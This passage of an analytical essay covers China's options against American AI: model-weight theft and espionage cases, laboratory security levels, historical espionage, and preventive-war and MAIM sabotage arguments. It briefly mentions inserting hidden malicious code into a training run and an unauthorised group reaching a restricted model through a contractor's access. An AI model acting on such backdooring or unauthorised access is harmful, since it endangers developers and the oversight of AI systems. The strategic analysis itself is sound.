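Other prosecutions similarly involve thefts by employees who wanted better jobs or companies of their own. The Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* describes how Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a start-up based in China. In February 2025, a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for leaking memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

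Chinese intelligence has run such operations itself in other industries. Mahmood describes Yanjun Xu, an intelligence officer who spent about five years recruiting people inside aviation companies to obtain engine designs. An American jury convicted him in 2021. Prosecutors have not yet brought a comparable case against an officer for stealing from an AI laboratory.

In December 2026, a grand jury indicted Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, for allegedly acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors say she met current and former American officials at the direction of Chinese intelligence, which wanted information about US-China relations. She has pleaded not guilty, and the charges contain no reference to AI laboratories (CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S*).

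The other took place inside OpenAI but has no known connection with China. In October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors accused him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room (Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026)). Executives used the room to discuss research, products and dealings with government agencies. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed weights or code (Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). Investigators have not publicly linked any foreign government to the device (National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*), and the charge is unproven.

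Theft of a file can go undetected because the owner still has the original, and undetected theft leaves no public record. Companies also sometimes keep quiet about intrusions they detect. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and learned details of its technology, but the public heard about it only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. Prosecutors mostly catch careless employees who leave a trail, so their cases are little evidence of what a competent intelligence service has taken.

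Some insiders think China has already stolen a great deal. Mahmood cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, in which laboratory employees joked that their own company was the leading Chinese AI laboratory because China was probably spying on everything it did. Some also believed that foreign states regularly stole frontier weights. These employees know how lax their security is, but few would be able to tell whether a theft had succeeded.

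The performance of Chinese models is a weak, indirect test of whether American model weights have been stolen. If Chinese companies had built their products on stolen copies of the best American models, those products should be about as good as the originals. Kimi K3 completely failed to write the most serious browser exploits, as described earlier, which suggests that Moonshot was not selling a disguised copy of a leading American model. But Chinese intelligence could still have a stolen copy that it keeps for itself.

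### How well laboratories protect their weights

Analysts usually describe the security of model weights using five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level is meant to stop stronger attackers than the level below it.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | What the attacker can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
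| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states, for a top priority | $1 billion and several years |

Mahmood cites an estimate that the largest training runs cost as much as $400 million in 2024. Even a $10 million operation to steal a model would therefore be cheap compared with training it. China also couldn't easily buy the chips for such a run, whatever it was willing to pay.

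RAND's report is now mainly useful for its definitions, because laboratories have improved their security since 2024. They still seem well short of the security needed to stop a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, was harsher, comparing their security to Swiss cheese. He relied on the same April 2025 Gladstone AI report as Mahmood, and that report's findings may no longer hold.

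The companies don't promise much more. Anthropic's security standard for its stronger models, which it put into effect in May 2025, is meant to protect against most attackers but not the best-resourced states. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security of about SL4 only for a model that could do AI research with little human involvement. This is a recommendation, so the company could release such a model with weaker security.

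In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its restricted launch. The group could apparently use the model, but no one has reported that it obtained the weights. If a company can't keep strangers from using a model it has shared with only a few partners, a determined state might get further.

Protection against the strongest attackers is still being planned. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of a standard for data centres with this level of protection, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In June, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). RAND estimated in 2024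 that reaching SL5 would take at least five years, even with those agencies' help. That means 2029 at the earliest, so China probably has several more years in which a top-priority operation could succeed. Better security may also make Beijing readier to attack American models, because it could no longer copy them.

Mahmood sees two main threats to the laboratories, hacking and unvetted foreign staff, and wants the government to set security standards with the industry. On foreign staff, he cites an estimate that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China, and notes that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. That law puts pressure on people, especially those with family in China. But the United States would lose far more than China if it pushed out over a third of its best researchers, many of whom would take their knowledge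 back to China. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Theodore Hall, one of the two physicists who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, was born in New York.

### Why China steals only once in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes the best-known account of weight theft. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company. They never steal its much more powerful successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4.

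AI 2027 assumes that China will probably get only one chance to steal model weights. Stealing weights is harder to hide than gradually stealing methods, so the company will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must therefore choose whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. After they steal Agent-2, the company and the national security agencies quickly make another theft slower and more difficult. China is also only two or three months behind by then, so a second theft would gain it little for the extra effort. A co-author later called the decision to include only one theft a toss-up.

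The scenario assumes the company will notice the theft, which is plausible but far from certain. If the company doesn't notice, it has no reason to tighten its security, and China can steal the next model too. Spies with lasting access would therefore be worth much more than the scenario assumes.

Waiting to steal a better model makes sense only if the expected improvement outweighs the risk of losing the opportunity. Suppose the best model becomes 50% more valuable every three months, and better security has a 20% chance of ending the opportunity in each of those periods. Waiting three months is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much as stealing now. If the model becomes only 10% more valuable, waiting is worth 0.88 times as much, and China would do better to steal at once. A government that expected AI progress to accelerate would tend to wait.

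A company could quickly make some improvements to its security after a theft. Within days, it can cut the number of people with access to the weights, so another attempt would take longer to prepare. But RAND estimated that reaching SL4 would take two to three years, and in the scenario Agent-4 appears only seven months after the theft. Strict security also slows down the company's own researchers, so managers will want to relax it. A second theft would be harder than the first, but still possible.

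The argument that another theft would gain China little is the weakest, because it is based on how many months China is behind. By September 2027 in the scenario, AI systems are doing the research, and the American company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A two-month lag equals more than eight years of progress at the old rate, so China would have a stronger reason to steal Agent-4 than it had to steal Agent-2.

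China's actual lag of six to eight months is also longer than its lag in *AI 2027*, which makes a first theft more valuable. If events otherwise resembled the scenario, China would be more likely to make repeated attempts than a single one, and the attempts would probably become more reckless as the models improved.

### What atomic spies gained for the Soviet Union

The Soviet atomic project is the usual example of espionage that changed the balance of power. Spies passed it about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. These covered uranium separation methods, plutonium data, factory plans, and the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union copied that design for its first test in August 1949.

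The Soviet project received the design from two sources, Hall and the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, who did not know about each other. This helped convince Soviet leaders that the design was not American disinformation. A thief of AI training methods would face the same doubt and have to test the methods with expensive training runs. Stolen weights are easier to check, since the thief only has to run the model.

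The stolen bomb design was so useful partly because the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's supply of high-quality ore. A simpler type of bomb needed large amounts of uranium-235, which is very hard to separate. The stolen design used plutonium, which the Soviet Union could make in reactors from poorer ore. The theft therefore weakened a control on materials, just as stealing a method that cuts the compute needed for training weakens controls on chips.

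Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project are modest. In 1951, a committee of the US Congress put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway put it at one to two years in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. By Holloway's estimate, the gap would have been five or six years without spies, so espionage shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

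Spies couldn't supply the uranium, the reactors or the thousands of trained engineers. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, reckoned that about 100 tonnes of uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany in 1945 saved a year, about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen design. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

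Espionage that saves only a year or two can still matter. The Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Without espionage, the United States would probably have been the only nuclear power when the war started.

### East Germany's industrial spies

East Germany's experience is a better test of whether theft can keep a country close to a moving frontier. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses a database in which the East German foreign intelligence service recorded what its informants sent between 1970 and 1989. The database lists well over 100,000 items, from technical documents to samples.

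The two economists sorted these items by industry and compared them with each industry's gap with West Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If espionage worked, the gap should have narrowed more in the years after an industry received a lot of stolen information.

Glitz and Meyersson estimate that by the end of the Cold War, the average productivity gap between East and West German industries would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without East German spying. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information, and industries that were already close to the West German level gained the most.

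The spies may have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, which would make espionage look more effective than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out with changes in the flow of information that depended on which informants happened to be in place. They could not check whether East German officials reported output honestly, and productivity figures for a planned economy are rough at best.

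Despite twenty years of successful spying, East Germany remained far behind. In 1988, its engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample one-megabit memory chip, but the country could produce only small numbers of them, while Japanese companies were already selling them worldwide. In *Seduced by Secrets* (2008), the historian Kristie Macrakis argues that copying kept East German industry permanently behind, because a country that waits for the next stolen design doesn't learn to make its own.

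### Why complex weapons resist copying

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a more general reason to doubt the value of theft. They argue that weapons have become harder to imitate because they have become more complex. A military aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A small error in any component can ruin the aircraft, and much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down.

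In their account, Germany matched the *Dreadnought*, a revolutionary British battleship, within a few years before the First World War because its shipyards and engineers already had most of the necessary skills. China took much longer to develop a rival to the American F-22 fighter, even though hackers had reportedly stolen a lot of data on American aircraft. Engines were the hardest part, and Yanjun Xu's long campaign against aviation companies didn't solve that problem. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a French-American manufacturer.

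China has since built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines. Gilli and Gilli could reply that this took more than a decade of learning and heavy spending, as their theory predicts. But the J-20 shows that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a determined country without stopping it.

### How much of this applies to AI

Stolen weights avoid the difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe. A fighter's blueprint is useless without people who know how to machine the parts, but a copy of the weights is identical to the original and works as soon as somebody runs it properly. Stealing weights is more like stealing a finished fighter that the thief can duplicate for free, although the thief still needs enough chips to run the copies.

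Building the next model, like building a jet engine, depends on judgement, much of which is tacit and can't be found in stolen files. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, notice when a large training run is going wrong, and decide which of many promising ideas should get scarce chips. Spies can pass on a list of settings, but the people who receive it may not know which settings still matter when the model is larger or the chips are different.

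Tacit knowledge protects the American lead in AI less than it protects an engine maker's lead, because China already has researchers who build models only months behind the frontier. Glitz and Meyersson likewise found that stolen information helped East Germany most where it was nearly level with West Germany. DeepSeek or Moonshot could probably learn more from a stolen method than a country with no serious laboratory could learn from a stolen model.

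East German industry seems the closest historical parallel to AI, because a model that leads the world today will be ordinary in a year. A country that relies on theft in such a field has to keep stealing, and even then it will probably remain somewhat behind. The Soviet Union needed to catch up on the atomic bomb only once, since a bomb that worked in 1949 would still destroy a city twenty years later. The Soviet case would be the better guide if some level of AI were enough to protect a country, or to threaten its rivals, whatever the rivals built afterwards.

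Automated AI research could greatly weaken the main reason to think that theft can't keep a country at the frontier. If a model can choose experiments and judge their results as well as the best people do, its weights contain research judgement, and whoever steals them gets automated researchers as well as a product. China would still have only a fifth of the chips to run those researchers and their experiments.

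## The argument for acting before a rival gets too far ahead

Copying and stealing help China only if it can still catch up afterwards. If American AI were about to give Washington power over China that Beijing could not undo by catching up later, Beijing might do better to attack American AI projects while it still could. Political scientists have studied this reasoning for decades as the theory of preventive war.

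### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning it, and a war would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state (60 − 10) and 30 to its opponent (40 − 10). Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

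In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight despite the costs of war. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises when a state is growing stronger and can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. In an invented example of how this leads to war, two states dispute a territory that yields 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it for both. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning in the first period but only a 20% chance in the second. War costs each side 10.

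1. If the declining state fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
2. If it waits, a war in the second period will be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to it. Its rival will therefore offer it 10 and keep the rest.
3. The most its rival can offer in the first period is the whole 100. Peace is worth at most 110 to the declining state, so it fights.

Both states would do better than in a war if the rising state handed over 40 in the second period. The declining state would get 140 instead of 130, and the rising state would get 60 instead of 50. But when the second period comes, the rising state will need to hand over only 10. The declining state knows this in advance, so it doesn't believe a promise of 40.

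If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, peace would be worth up to 140 and it wouldn't attack. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several apparently different causes of war to this mechanism, in which power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state can't compensate its opponent in advance. A slower shift leaves time for concessions along the way.

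In the AI competition, the United States would be the rising state and China the declining one, even though the United States is already stronger. The model fits imperfectly, because victory in the example settles who owns the territory, whereas Americans could rebuild a wrecked data centre, and because a nuclear power that loses a war can still devastate the winner.

The theory also suggests that Beijing would have little reason to trust an American promise to share the benefits of superintelligence later. Chips delivered now would be a more credible offer, because they raise China's future power and Washington can't easily take them back. Delaney mentions a stranger possibility, in which the United States writes into its AI's specifications that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He suspects Washington would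 be reluctant to accept such tight limits. Beijing would also need some way to check that the AI followed the rules.

### When acting would be worth the cost

The simple rule given earlier left out what China would lose by no longer being able to follow. As before, *p* is the probability of American domination if China does nothing, and *V* is China's loss from it. Let *q* be the probability if China acts, *C* the expected cost of retaliation, including any war, and *F* the value of the chips, models, research and trade that China would forfeit. Acting is worthwhile only if

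(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C* + *F*.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *p* is 20%. China considers widespread sabotage, which would prevent domination in 40% of the cases where it would otherwise happen, so *q* is 12% and the benefit is 8. Sabotage has a 50% chance of provoking sanctions and counter-sabotage, in which China would lose 4, and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, in which it would lose 100, so *C* is 2 + 5 = 7. China would lose another 3 by giving up the benefits of following. The total expected loss of 10 exceeds the benefit of 8, so China should hold back.

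It would break even with *p* at 25%, since 40% of 25 is 10, or with *p* still at 20% and the risk of nuclear war at 3% instead of 5%. These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how China's leaders weigh the two disasters. If they considered nuclear war twice as bad as American domination, *C* would rise to 12 and the break-even value of *p* to 37.5%.

A government can also choose how severe its action is. The next table, again with invented numbers, compares the sabotage above with a milder and a harsher option.

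| Action | Share of cases in which it prevents domination | Total cost (*C* + *F*) | Break-even *p* | Net benefit if *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 10% | 1.5 | 15% | 6.5 |
| Widespread sabotage | 40% | 10 | 25% | 22 |
| Missile strikes | 60% | 45 | 75% | 3 |

With these numbers, missile strikes are better than doing nothing once *p* passes 75%. But they are never China's best choice, even if domination is certain, because sabotage brings two-thirds of the benefit with less than a quarter of the harm. A government desperate enough to act still has reason to prefer sabotage, unless it has already tried it and failed.

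An attack could even make *q* larger than *p*. The US government might respond by putting the laboratories under military protection, giving them more money and cutting Chinese companies off from all American technology. China would then be further behind than if it had done nothing.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that rivals have reason to fear a state's bid for superintelligence because the state could dominate everyone else if it controls the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary, and they argue that a state that expects this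 won't make the bid.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate. But under MAIM, a state that wants to keep the peace must be ready to strike first, at a rival that hasn't attacked anyone.

Delaney breaks the thesis into three claims and gives his confidence in each. He is about 70% confident that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. He gives about a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects if it expected this, and a 60% chance that the United States would respond to an attack by backing down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives the whole thesis a probability of about 25%.

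Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but his own figures imply a higher one. He counts China as attacking only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so the chance of such a delay is already 42% (0.7 × 0.6), whatever the United States does next. Neither figure is a forecast for the coming years, because both assume that the United States is on its way to building superintelligence alone.

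The result is also sensitive to the probability assigned to each claim. If each were 50% likely, the product would be 12.5%, and if each were 80% likely, it would be 51%. Delaney offers his numbers as personal judgements, and they are most useful for finding where people disagree.

### Whether China would expect to be overpowered

Delaney thinks so mainly because automated research could quickly widen a small lead. He also expects Chinese intelligence to watch American laboratories closely enough to notice. The argument fails if progress is so fast that China doesn't see the danger in time, or so slow that the United States never gets far enough ahead to dominate other countries. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond.

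Fearon's 1995 article supplied much of the theory, but he doubts that the theory applies here. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only through a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target.

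The weaker side would have many countermeasures. It could build decoys or choose its line of attack by tossing a coin, which no intelligence can predict. It could keep missile submarines in a lake such as Qinghai, beyond the enemy navy's reach, an idea that Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. If missile defences became perfect, it could smuggle warheads into the enemy's country. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, both affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar case in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez.

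Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that a superintelligence could easily disable China's nuclear deterrent. It is weaker if events move quickly, because China would need time to build decoys and hide warheads. He accepts that how fast it could do so depends on politics and organisation. The attacker would also need time, since new weapons require factories, tests and trained crews. China is already enlarging its arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated in 2024 at more than 600 warheads, rising to over 1,000 by 2030.

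But nuclear weapons give a government little protection against a rival that tries to bring it down by manipulating its political system. Karl Mueller of RAND, in a footnote to his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists such manipulation among four powers that enthusiasts expect advanced AI to give a state, along with irresistible military and cyber offence, invulnerable defences and explosive economic growth. Fearon expects AI to make subversion easier, although he considers control over the beliefs of whole populations fanciful. The Chinese Communist Party worries constantly about foreign subversion, and might fear losing power this way more than it fears invasion.

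Delaney's 70% therefore seems too high for China's present leaders, whose public statements about superintelligence are cautious and divided. He expects Chinese awareness to grow considerably in the coming years, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will ever lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China could be working on other designs when the Americans succeed.

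### Whether China would attack

If China did expect to be overpowered, its leaders would have little reason to trust American restraint, which is the commitment problem in its most severe form. The United States has helped overthrow governments it saw as threats to its interests, and with a decisive advantage it would have less to fear from international pressure. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that launched a disastrous war because the alternative looked even worse, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who were losing the AI race could feel the same way.

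Unlike Japan, which couldn't copy American oil, China can copy American AI. Mueller suggests that Beijing may be content to let the Americans reach artificial general intelligence first, expecting China to make better use of it. In that case, an attack would be counterproductive and espionage would be the priority. Delaney similarly says that the United States may never get a long lead if progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal model weights when AI research is largely automated. He gives China's shortage of chips as a counter-argument.

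Fear of escalation is another reason to hold back. Nuclear powers have never fought a major war directly with each other. Delaney adds that data centres are closely tied to the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might read an attack on them as the start of something larger. Governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, but a missile attack on another country's civilian AI industry would be far outside current practice. But Delaney points out that norms can change, as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

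The argument for sabotage is stronger if the two countries are already at war over Taiwan. China would by then have suffered much of the harm it would expect from retaliation, so attacking American AI would add less. In the earlier example, if the war had already cut *C* from 7 to 2 and *F* from 3 to zero, sabotage would break even at a *p* of 5% instead of 25%.

Delaney gives this claim a 60% probability, which requires Beijing both to be willing to attack and to succeed in causing a six-month delay. That implies something like an 80% chance that China tries and a 75% chance that it succeeds. Both are high for a country that can probably keep following the frontier, so of his three figures, this one looks most likely to be too high.

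### Whether the United States would back down

Delaney's case for American restraint is that most voters care little about dominating China but would care a great deal about a nuclear war. A settlement in which both countries survive as great powers would still give the United States most of what it wants. China could make this easier by limiting its own AI projects at the same time. If it attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, Washington would probably escalate. An American president might also present a slowdown as a response to safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than giving in to a threat.

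Attacks on American soil in 1941 and 2001 led to wars rather than concessions, which is a reason to doubt that an attack would make Washington negotiate. Delaney recognises that hawks could win the argument even if negotiation were wiser. A quiet cyberattack that killed nobody might get a calmer response, but it would also put less pressure on Washington to stop.

The United States might avoid having to choose between surrender and war by continuing its training in hardened underground sites or spreading it over many locations. Delaney answers that AI computing is still concentrated in a few places, and that moving it would take time, during which China could catch up. China could also insert hidden malicious code into a training run, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans might then not trust the finished model with weapons or military planning, even if it worked perfectly.

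### Red lines, visibility and credibility

MAIM works as a deterrent only if the United States knows what would provoke an attack, believes that China can detect such a provocation, and expects China to carry out its threat. Critics doubt that any of these conditions holds. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have published a reply, and Delaney takes some of the counter-arguments he collects from it.

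There is no agreed point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Recursive self-improvement is the threshold most often suggested, but it would probably come on gradually. The United States could also enlarge its computing clusters and training runs in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. The reply is that a threat can deter even when its threshold is vague. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably send more jets if it were sure that nobody would shoot. China could also make its limits known by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate before larger ones.

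The comparison with jets is only partly convincing. A jet in another country's airspace appears on radar within minutes, and NATO and Russia have had decades of practice interpreting each other's behaviour. Progress inside an AI laboratory is much harder to see, and rivals have had no comparable practice interpreting it.

According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Some arithmetic helps to show how reliable it would have to be. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 5% chance that an American company is within months of superintelligence. Their sources would raise the alarm in 80% of the cases where this was true, but also in 10% of the cases where it wasn't. After an alarm, the probability is

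(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

If domination would follow in 70% of cases, *p* is 21%, below the 25% at which sabotage broke even in the earlier example. A second, independent alarm would raise the probability to 77% and *p* to 54%. Two good informants might therefore give China an adequate basis for an attack, while one would not.

Supporters of MAIM reply that American laboratories are badly protected, so China can follow their work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want more transparency about what happens in data centres. Delaney goes further, arguing that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose SL5, the highest level of laboratory security, so that rivals can see what is going on and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles. Few American companies or officials are likely to accept that advice, since it would also leave the weights open to theft.

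The RAND essay's most basic objection is that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might assume that China was bluffing again. The reply is that China could start with minor attacks and escalate, and each attack would make its next threat more believable.

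Gradual escalation makes it easier to believe that China would begin a sabotage campaign, but not that the campaign would succeed. Cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage are cheap and deniable, but Mueller notes that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do only limited damage. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because an attack can't serve as a warning if Washington takes it for an accident. China would have to admit privately to what it had done, and so give up deniability.

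Sabotage that is never attributed to China might still be worth doing just to delay American AI projects. This makes it easier to imagine China harassing those projects than both governments settling into the stable standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for.

### How likely analysts think an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, take a broader approach. Their RAND working paper asks what would have to be true for any state to attack a rival over AI. RAND later published the work as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In it they name four variables:

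- the kind of power shift that leaders expect, especially how large, fast and lasting it would be;
- how well the available forms of preventive action would work;
- what those actions would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either because it will attack or because it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

All but the last correspond to terms in the decision rule. Expectations about the power shift determine *p* and *V*, the effectiveness of an attack determines the difference between *p* and *q*, and its cost is *C* + *F*. The last is the belief that conflict is inevitable. A leader who holds it will no longer count war as a cost of acting now, and will instead compare a war today with a worse one later.

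Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios in which the pressure to act could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from getting one. The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and believe that whoever gets there first will stay ahead.

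In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark observes that people who work on AI policy want to tell political leaders how powerful the technology may become, but that leaders who believe them may be more willing to attack (Clark, 2025). He still seems to prefer that leaders know. The same problem applies to Beijing, where a better understanding of superintelligence could lead to sabotage as easily as to arms control.

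The RAND researchers propose making attacks less useful. If developing advanced AI requires enormous computing clusters, the United States can spread them out, harden them and build spares, so that destroying a few sites wouldn't stop the work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose preparing to avoid a strategic disaster however the race goes, rather than trying to win it or slow it down.

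This is close to the opposite of MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres placed far from cities, where a rival could sabotage them with less loss of life and less danger of a wider war. Mueller mentions that a state can instead put likely targets near civilians to make its threat of retaliation more believable. The underlying disagreement is about whether the world is safer when China can stop an American project or when it can't. Leaving projects vulnerable is useful if the main danger is a race to superintelligence, but if the main danger is a war over AI, it's better for Beijing to see no point in attacking.

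Retaliation in kind may not be enough to deter China. If China is losing the race, it might welcome the destruction of both countries' AI industries, because the United States would lose more. Mueller therefore thinks Washington would have to threaten something worse than damage to Chinese data centres. Such a threat is credible as a response to a missile strike, but much less so as a response to an unexplained fire in a substation.

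### The higher estimate in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rate the danger of war much higher. They dispute the argument that the United States must race to superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that China would also recognize this advantage and see an American project as a threat to its existence.

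They see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but this would contradict the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States might keep the project secret, but they think this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or China might believe that it could win the race itself, but then the United States couldn't be confident of winning.

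A full-scale nuclear attack would make no sense for China, because American retaliation would be as bad as the outcome it feared. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack might seem more reasonable. China could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that Washington's own fear of nuclear war would keep the conflict limited. Being able to attack without nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely, because China might expect a milder response.

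The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Katzke and Futerman describe how dangerous a race would be if their assumptions held. Burdette and Demelash estimate the danger without taking those assumptions for granted, and agree that it would be highest if leaders came to hold them. If there were a 10% chance that Beijing became convinced that superintelligence would be decisive and that the United States was about to get it, and a 30% chance of war in that case, the overall risk of war from this cause would be 3%. One could reasonably call that risk low and still say that convincing Beijing would be extremely dangerous.

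*The Manhattan Trap* and Fearon differ most on nuclear deterrence. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on superintelligence making China's warheads useless, or at least on Chinese leaders believing that it will. If Fearon is right that it can't, China can wait, because it could still deter an attack after the United States had won the race. Katzke and Futerman accept this themselves when they write that an advantage that can still be deterred isn't decisive.

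The argument for acting early also requires AI progress to be sudden but visible in advance. Gradual progress arguably wouldn't be decisive, because other states could keep up with projects of their own. But if progress is sudden, China has little time to notice and respond, unless it decides years beforehand based on a forecast. Beijing could tell from the size of an American project that the Americans were trying, but not how close they were.

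Katzke and Futerman's third exception matters more than they suggest. China would only have to believe that it could stay close enough behind to deny the United States a decisive lead, not that it could win the race. It has roughly done this since 2023. As long as Chinese leaders think a lag of six to eight months is tolerable, the assumptions behind *The Manhattan Trap* don't hold. That could change if automated research made the same lag much more dangerous, or if better security and tighter chip controls made it much longer.

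### The follower as a target

Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies means that China has to worry about being attacked as well as being left behind. A government that already has artificial general intelligence knows that the technology works, so it no longer has to act on a forecast. It may also have better cyberweapons and better intelligence than it had a year before, and its target is weaker. A government trying to stop a rival's first success has none of these advantages.

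Following the frontier is less safe for China in this situation than it looks. If China were seven months behind when an American monopoly began, it would end that monopoly seven months later. If American leaders thought the monopoly worth keeping, they would have those months to sabotage Chinese data centres or demand that China stop its work. The closer China was, the less time they would have and the more tempted they might be to hurry.

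China's nuclear weapons would still make an open attack on it very dangerous, so covert sabotage is again easier to imagine than missiles. In the decision rule, the risk of an American attack of either kind makes following less attractive and so reduces *F*, the value of what China would give up by acting. It could also make prevention harder to distinguish from pre-emption. If Beijing believed an American attack on its data centres was only weeks away, it could attack first and claim to be defending itself.

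## Ways of slowing American AI without armed force

China can try to slow American AI without attacking anything openly. It has restricted exports of minerals that American industry needs, and American agencies say its hackers have spent years inside American infrastructure networks. It has also begun to talk to the United States about AI. None of this has visibly slowed American laboratories, and most of it would probably delay them by only weeks or a few months. An agreement could slow them more, but the United States would have to sign it.

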